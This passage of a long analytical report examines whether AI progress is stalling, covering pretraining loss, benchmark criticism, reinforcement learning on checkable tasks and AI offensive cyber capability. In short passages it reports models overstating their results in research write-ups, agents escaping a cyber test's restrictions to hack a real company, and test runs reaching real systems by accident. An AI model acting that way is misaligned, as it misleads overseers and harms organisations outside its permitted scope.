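Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person. That is a weaker claim than the title suggests. Models could keep improving for years, at hacking or anything else, and the claim would still hold if scaling alone never produced AGI. The essay's suggestion that returns might already be diminishing in March 2022 was easier to test, and it was premature. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, was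 far more capable than GPT-3.

The claim returned in autumn 2024, this time with support from inside the companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that researchers were now back in an "age of wonder and discovery". At a conference that December, he explained that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to collect text from.

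Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall". He and Sutskever could both be right, because Sutskever was talking about pretraining and expected other methods to take over.

### What happened to pretraining

Outsiders could not check these claims until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives pretraining results for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The paper tests base models, which have had only pretraining, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data.

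The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in the sample, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

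*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards. At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, compared with less than 0.09 from 2022 until then.

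The factor of seven is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The data support the 2024 reports, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 a year later. So a larger pretraining run still reduced the loss, even when many people thought scaling had stopped working.

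OpenAI's models still became much more capable during the flat period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Cyber-ECI does for hacking. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on such a scale. OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes.

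OpenAI's flat period might have come from a general limit on pretraining or from problems specific to the company. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the steep fall in 2026 was partly OpenAI catching up, so it may not continue at the same rate.

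Anthropic's experience also suggests that the problem was specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's loss falling over time. Techkoll reports METR's comparison of the two companies. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling before then. The companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But if Anthropic's pretraining kept improving while OpenAI's stood still, a general limit is unlikely to have caused the standstill.

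Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample was small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the flat period look flatter than it was, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

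The limited supply of text, which Sutskever pointed out, is still a reason to expect trouble, though better text can partly make up for it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. The exact figures may not apply to frontier models, which are far larger.

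A real limit on pretraining would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss but different release dates. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, progress could continue at about half speed without any improvement in pretraining.

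Conversely, faster improvements in pretraining do not seem to have made overall progress much faster. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. METR's tentative explanation is that benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses extra output tokens, and that this skill and pretraining improved at different times.

The scaling argument has failed as a forecast that AI progress would stop, though it accurately described OpenAI's pretraining in 2024, which stalled temporarily. Marcus's claim that scaling alone will not produce AGI has not been disproved, and companies may never test it because they now combine scaling with so many other methods.

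### GPT-5 and its disappointed users

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Many users found it only slightly better than what they already had, or worse. Some missed the friendlier tone of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew at launch and soon restored for paying customers. Altman admitted the software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow modes had broken on the first day, which made the model seem much less capable. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?"

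Measurements from the time show modest progress. A LessWrong user, tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for software tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1 hour 50 minutes | below 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, and its 50% horizon was about one and a half times as long. At that pace, the horizon would double every six or seven months. METR's long-term trend was a doubling every seven months, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* places GPT-5 slightly ahead of that trend.

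GPT-5 looked worse on ECI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150, only 1 point above o3. o3 users therefore had little improvement to notice, while GPT-4o users got a model 23 points better. The result counted against the most aggressive forecasts of the time. tdko saw it as strong evidence against the forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario that the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025.

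Models released after GPT-5 have scored much higher than it did, which is evidence against the claim that GPT-5 marked the beginning of a wall. OpenAI's score on its hardest capture-the-flag (CTF) cyber challenges nearly tripled within about three months. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, had reached about 16 hours by May 2026. This was seven times GPT-5's horizon, a doubling roughly every three months.

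ECI scores also rose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. That put the best score 24 points higher than 15 months earlier, when GPT-5 came out. The gain works out to about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a wall, though one record above the trend line doesn't prove that the trend has become steeper.

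Users may still find new models disappointing, because the old ones already handle many everyday requests easily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but much better for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who mainly wants help with emails could try both and reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. The reception of GPT-5 was evidence about how OpenAI launched it and what people used it for. Later models have refuted the idea that it showed AI hitting a wall.

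### The criticism that benchmarks mislead

METR's 16-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) accepted that Mythos Preview was much better at coding than earlier models, but argued that people were reading too much into METR's graph. The graph covered only software tasks, and METR counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded half the time. Marcus called 50% "a low bar" and described reliability as the key problem with generative AI.

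Marcus had criticised the first version of the graph a year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that the benchmark's design makes it unsuitable as the main indicator of AI progress.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes at 80%. Extrapolating the same logistic curve beyond the measured range, the horizon would be about 4 minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% could therefore be unfit for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

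Reliability could also improve more slowly than the headline 50% horizon. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by only 25%. But this compares only two models, and AISI's November 2025 estimate for cyber tasks showed no such gap. AISI's later estimate, which shows faster growth, is for the 80% horizon, so Marcus's objection to a 50% standard doesn't apply to it.

Nobody has a good measurement of what models can do with 99% reliability. An evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time on some kind of task. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

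Automatic scoring can also overstate ability. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, METR examined AI agents' fixes for software problems that had passed the benchmark's tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. An agent that scores 80% on such a benchmark might therefore produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time. If the share of rejected work stays at half, the true success rate still grows in proportion to the score, so the benchmark overstates ability but not its relative growth. If models are learning to pass the tests without writing better code, the benchmark overstates the growth too.

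A high general score doesn't guarantee competent office work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test was demanding and had a single threshold, so it can't show how much closer these models came to meeting it than models from a year earlier.

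Marcus also expected Mythos Preview to score under 20%, perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many paid online projects an AI system can complete to an acceptable standard. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95% that April. A score just under 20% would therefore have been about four times the success rate at the time, so a score that low would not have been a sign that progress had stopped.

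Marcus also objected that much recent progress probably came from symbolic tools, such as software that runs and checks the model's code, and little from larger models. Marcus saw this as support for the 2022 essay's case for combining neural networks with symbols. Tools clearly help, and hardly any cyber test would be possible without them. But newer models score higher than older ones with the same tools, so tools can't be the whole explanation. For someone worried about attacks, it makes little difference whether the ability comes from the model or from the software around it.

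Marcus compared people who extend the graph indefinitely to parents who expect a baby to keep doubling in weight until it leaves for college. Exponential growth in task length must end at some point, but the comparison gives no date, so it can't show that growth is ending now.

METR shares some of the critics' concerns about measurement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The criticism of benchmarks is a valid warning that high-scoring models may be unreliable, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that models are improving, because scores have risen on so many different tests, including tests that require 80% success.

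### Are the gains confined to tasks a computer can check?

The measured acceleration in AI progress is mostly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's early data and checked which best predicted the later data.

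Progress had sped up on the first three. The best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for older kinds of model, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, so there was no sign of a speed-up. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

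Epoch AI warned that its three accelerating measures mostly cover work that is easy to check automatically. Marcus similarly suggested in May that the techniques behind Mythos Preview probably work best in coding and mathematics. If so, AI could keep improving at hacking but much more slowly at most other work.

### Why checkable tasks suit reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from above-average attempts and less likely to repeat those from below-average ones.

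Suppose a model tries a hacking puzzle 16 times and finds the flag 4 times. If each success earns 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each success a score of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training software doesn't need an example of a correct solution, only a program that can recognise the flag.

The task must also be neither too hard nor too easy. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81% for a model with a 10% chance per attempt. Training on a kind of task therefore becomes much more productive once the model can occasionally solve it.

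Hacking fits these requirements well because a program can check for the right flag or a crash. Programs can also check mathematics problems with numerical answers and code with automatic tests.

When Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model with reinforcement learning, scores on mathematics and programming tests kept climbing over many thousands of steps. They rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain took more training than the one before.

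Other work gives a much poorer training signal. No program can reliably decide whether a business strategy is wise or a history essay is insightful. If experts needed ten minutes to grade each attempt, grading 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would take them more than 26,000 hours. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to produce work that the judge scores highly instead of better work. Even automatic checks can miss much of what people want, as with the code that passed its tests but would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

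### How general are the gains?

The evidence on whether progress extends beyond checkable tasks is mixed. The best evidence that it does is the MIT study of text-based tasks from many occupations, which found that the length of tasks that models could complete grew about as fast as in software. Many of those tasks have no automatic check, so either the skills that models gain from code and mathematics carry over to other work, or developers have found other ways to train them. All six models failed at tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is evidence against broader progress, but that test measured how well the models performed, not how fast models were improving.

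Some leading models also still guess when they lack the correct answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and measured how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

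These rates are serious for anyone who relies on the answers, but they are weak evidence of a fundamental limit. Factual answers are usually easy to check, so the cause may be what developers reward. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing, although a model can also achieve a low rate by declining too many questions.

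Originality is another possible weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality.

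This failure doesn't fit neatly into the argument about checkable tasks, because a computer can measure how well a training method works. But each check is slow and expensive because it requires training a model. A model trying to crash a program can test an idea in seconds and try thousands of variations. So the useful distinction may be between tasks with quick, cheap feedback and all others.

Models have produced original results elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and Techkoll reports OpenAI's announcement that an AI model has disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. These results count against the idea that current models can only repeat what people already know. But researchers can check a proof or a calculation step by step, so they also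 fit the view that progress is fastest where checking is possible.

A related argument is that reinforcement learning gave AI a one-time boost that will soon end. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that progress sped up because companies were rapidly raising the computing power used for reinforcement learning to the level used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, this source of fast growth would end, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

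ECI scores give some support to the idea that each company got a single boost, but so far the boost has not worn off. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and that each company's scores then rose steadily at the new rate. If OpenAI's boost had worn off, its rate should have returned to the old one. Anthropic's faster period is still too short to judge.

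### Why cyber scores cannot settle the question

The claim that AI improves mainly at tasks that can be checked automatically still stands, and higher cyber scores can't refute it. Nearly every cyber test has an automatic check, because evaluators need one to score it, so we would expect scores to rise whether progress is general or confined to checkable tasks.

The harder cyber tests have this problem too. Even on Zero Energy, where the Astra models had to find their own route, a program could check whether they had gained control of the right computers, and they got quick feedback from each command. The result is good evidence that models can handle long, unfamiliar tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about work where nobody can tell for weeks whether a decision was right.

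Progress at hacking without special training for it, as with Claude Opus 5, would not settle the matter either. It suggests that skills transfer to hacking from other areas, but those skills may have come mostly from programming, where results can also be checked.

A better test would follow several generations of models on work that only people can judge. Experts would grade the results without knowing which model or person produced them, and the tasks and standards would stay the same each year. If scores on that work rose about as fast as scores on programming and hacking, the argument would be much weaker. If they rose much more slowly, AI could be hitting a wall in some kinds of work even while its cyber scores kept rising.

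## Do higher scores mean more ability against real systems?

Models with higher scores are better at attacking real systems, but nobody can yet calculate how many more attacks will succeed when scores rise. Software companies have reported far more serious flaws since they got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them.

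### What the tests leave out

The biggest omission from these tests is a defender who fights back. Without one, a slow attack on Zero Energy scored as well as a fast one. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance each hour (a made-up figure) of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, would finish undisturbed 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. Two models with the same perfect score could therefore do very differently against a staffed network.

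Getting caught also has no consequences in a test, whereas a real attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access for good, show the defenders what to fix, or leave evidence for the police.

Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could make attacks either harder or easier. Zorz quotes AISI acknowledging that a network without cloud services, like Zero Energy, "is unusual today", so skills that worked there may not carry over. But many real networks have old, unpatched equipment, which gives an attacker more ways in. The goal in Zero Energy was also limited to gaining control. Someone who wanted to harm the company would still have had to steal its research or disrupt its work.

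The safeguards that AISI disabled for its tests would hold back some attackers who use public models. Such safeguards do much less against attackers who use open-weight models, because anyone can modify those models.

### Are models finding more flaws in real software?

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The organisations had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Their total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These figures will probably grow, because newly found flaws can take time to reach the public record.

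The flaws were in real products, so a badly designed benchmark can't explain the increase. It could still come from a surge in spending. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI paid for a similar programme, Daybreak. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

A count of flaws can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an older model has a 1% chance of spotting a certain flaw each time it reads the code, and a newer one has a 10% chance. If the readings are independent, the older model has a 63% chance of finding the flaw in 100 readings, and the newer one has a 65% chance in 10. Measuring the model's contribution would require running both models on the same code with the same budget.

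The companies' own accounts are favourable, but most of them also lack a comparison with earlier models. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses) in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times as fast as the company's earlier testing, but it doesn't show how much the models have improved on earlier ones, and it covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division did say it was better than previous models.

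### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, was a particularly hard test for Mythos Preview because people and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan of about 178,000 lines in May. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

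Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools and concluded that the hype around it was "primarily marketing".

The comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview, as Stenberg partly acknowledges, because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos Preview could have found. But by late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, and Mythos Preview's scan had found at most one of them. Outside researchers, many of them using AI, were sending in more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Some of the vulnerabilities that the scan missed may have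 been in code it didn't cover. Even so, many people searching repeatedly seem to have found more than the strongest model did in one scan, which fits the idea that spending drove much of the rise at the 21 organisations.

AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, went further and argued that much of this work doesn't need a frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the section of the FreeBSD operating system where Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Their results varied much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, where only one model worked out the full problem.

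The hard part of finding a flaw is often knowing where to look, and AISLE had already worked that out for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the models got hints about what was wrong. Fort accepts that the test doesn't show small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

The models also raised false alarms. After a critic pointed out that one of them still reported the flaw in the repaired code, AISLE ran six of the models three times each on both the original and repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

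A false-alarm rate that high would make a tool nearly useless on a large program. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions had a flaw, a model that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the rest would produce about 6,670 warnings, of which only one in 667 would be real. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks more like a flawed one than ordinary code does. Fort responds that the software around the model should filter out such mistakes.

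AISLE has also searched FreeBSD with its complete system, which is a more realistic test. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found three vulnerabilities that Anthropic's earlier scan had missed, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. Mythos Preview, however, found a flaw in curl that AISLE's tools had missed. Neither result shows whether AISLE's system or Mythos Preview would find more on the same budget. The FreeBSD result also doesn't show what small models can do alone, because AISLE combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained on its own security expertise, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). AISLE sells this system, so it benefits if customers believe that they don't need Anthropic's most expensive model.

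### Why the advance in exploitation is clearer

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development but that its advance in vulnerability discovery was unclear. One reason is that exploit development had better tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give every model the same known flaws, and scores on them still have room to rise. No comparable test existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI had to rely on counts of flaws found and companies' accounts.

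Results on real software showed the same trend. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice, but Mythos Preview often could, even with very little information about the flaw.

Spending more may also make up for a lack of skill better in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. Many cheap models can search different parts of a program at once, and only one of them has to notice the problem. An exploit only works if a series of dependent steps work together, so a thousand half-finished exploits may be useless. When AISLE asked its small models how to get past a central obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, none of them thought of Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but AISLE didn't check whether any would work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that such studies don't rule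 out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building usable exploits.

Skill at exploitation also makes discovery more useful, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and helps show how serious it is. Epoch AI thinks this accounts for most of Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report, confirming one real flaw takes four hours when half the reports are right, and forty when one in twenty is. A model that finds no more flaws than its predecessor can therefore still save both defenders and attackers a great deal of work.

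### Can people without expertise use these abilities?

An expert might get much more out of a model than a beginner, in which case high scores would say little about how many people could carry out an attack. The US research organisation RAND has evidence on this from the same hacking puzzles at two points in time. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared an earlier study of human participants with a new test of AI agents:

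| | Earlier study | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | novices and technical users, some with a security background | Claude Code, with minimal human oversight |
| AI models | frontier models of August 2025, used as chatbots | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | eight hours for the harder challenges | under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges solved | almost none | all |

In the earlier study, access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how well people did. In the new test, the agents solved every challenge for less than $20 in total. RAND's prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

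The later study used newer models and let them run commands themselves instead of telling a person what to type. We can't separate the effects of these two changes, so the results are poor evidence of how fast the models alone improved. They do show how much a score can depend on the way people use a model. A beginner with a chatbot may not understand its advice or notice a mistake, while an agent receives the error message and tries again.

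RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That inference is reasonable, but the new test included no novices. One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target system, so not every run was a fresh attempt. RAND treats this as a risk in its own right, because an agent might exploit a real break-in that a company had only partly cleaned up.

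RAND used publicly available models, whose safeguards evidently didn't stop them from solving the puzzles. The models might have refused more often if asked to attack a real company. The puzzles also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would be much more expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

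### What have real incidents shown?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. So real attackers were already using models that scored far below today's best to do substantial work. But a single campaign can't show whether such attacks are becoming more common, and Anthropic knew about this one because the attackers used its service. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers are harder to count.

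In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the restrictions of a cyber test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Cyber roundup* (2026) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a model that scores zero on a hard range can still harm real companies. But the incident is hard to compare with a test score because about 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR.

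On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This is good evidence that AI can help find important flaws nobody knew about, in an area that the usual cyber benchmarks hardly cover. It can't be placed on a trend line, because there is no series of earlier results and the companies haven't named the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

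Other test runs have reached real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report for the security news site The Record, says this happened over the summer with models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, and didn't need the advanced skills that the hardest benchmarks measure.

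The same is true of the attacks that criminals and governments are now carrying out. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agents were fast, persistent and cheap to run, but noisy and so easy to detect.

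Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements may be compatible. Criminals could be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks much more than the total. Victims may also take weeks to discover and report an attack. The NCSC's statement gives no figures, so it can't show how closely attacks follow benchmark scores.

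If most attackers use cheap open models against known weaknesses, the best closed model's score is a poor guide to this year's attacks. The scores of models that attackers can easily get, and the number of organisations that haven't fixed known weaknesses, probably matter more.

### The NCSC's December assessment

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh. It judged the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's Cyber Essentials standard or Cyber Assessment Framework. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

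The NCSC also warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Both judgements are sensible. The Astra models beat a network that followed many good security practices, so a network with weaker protection should be easier to attack if nobody is monitoring it. The test provides much less evidence about attacks on a well-protected network with a security team on duty.

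The NCSC gave mostly familiar advice, telling organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, remove old equipment, and install security updates on exposed systems within hours instead of days. It also said that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The advice is based on a change in what models can do, since the agency hasn't reported a wave of attacks like the one in the test.

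### How much harm do scores predict when defenders have the same models?

Defenders have already gained a lot from better models. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. The UK government's Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot of frontier AI on the government's own networks. After it was expanded to live systems, it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical.

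The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they can monitor and change their own networks and decide what counts as normal behaviour, but says they will need investment and discipline to use it.

In the short term, AI may help attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as a working exploit. Defenders often don't know whether an action has made them safer, and a mistake can shut down the business they are protecting, so a person has to approve what they do. AI may generally improve faster at work whose results can be checked, so models could improve more slowly at defence than at attack.

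Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has fixed it. Stenberg now spends almost every working day on curl's security reports, checking claims, writing fixes and preparing announcements, and says large numbers of reports keep coming. Better AI affects other parts of defence less. A commentary published by the think tank RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills and insider threats.

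Once a flaw is public, the harm depends partly on whether attackers can build an exploit before defenders install the update. Suppose attackers need ten days to build an exploit and a company installs the update after fourteen, leaving it exposed for four days. If a better model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for thirteen days unless it also updates faster. Making the attackers ten times faster therefore roughly triples the exposure. A company that installs the update within hours is not exposed to that exploit in either case.

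## What can the trend say about the next year?

The trend supports a forecast that the best AI models will be clearly better at hacking by the end of 2027 than they are now. At the doubling times that evaluators have estimated since late 2025, the models would complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long as those they complete now. The trend can't show when a model will pass a particular threshold, or whether it will succeed against a network that people are defending. Most recent forecasts have been too low, and the next ones may be too, because AI does a growing share of the research that produces new models.

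### A worked forecast

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. The table extends that figure using three doubling times. Two are AISI's estimates, 8 months and 4.7 months, and the third is 4 months, which is close to the doubling time for software tasks. The table is only an illustration, because a proper forecast would start from the trend line rather than a single model.

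| Time after Sonnet 4.5 | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 12 months | 45 minutes | 94 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 24 months | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours | 17 hours |
| 36 months | 6 hours | 54 hours | 137 hours |

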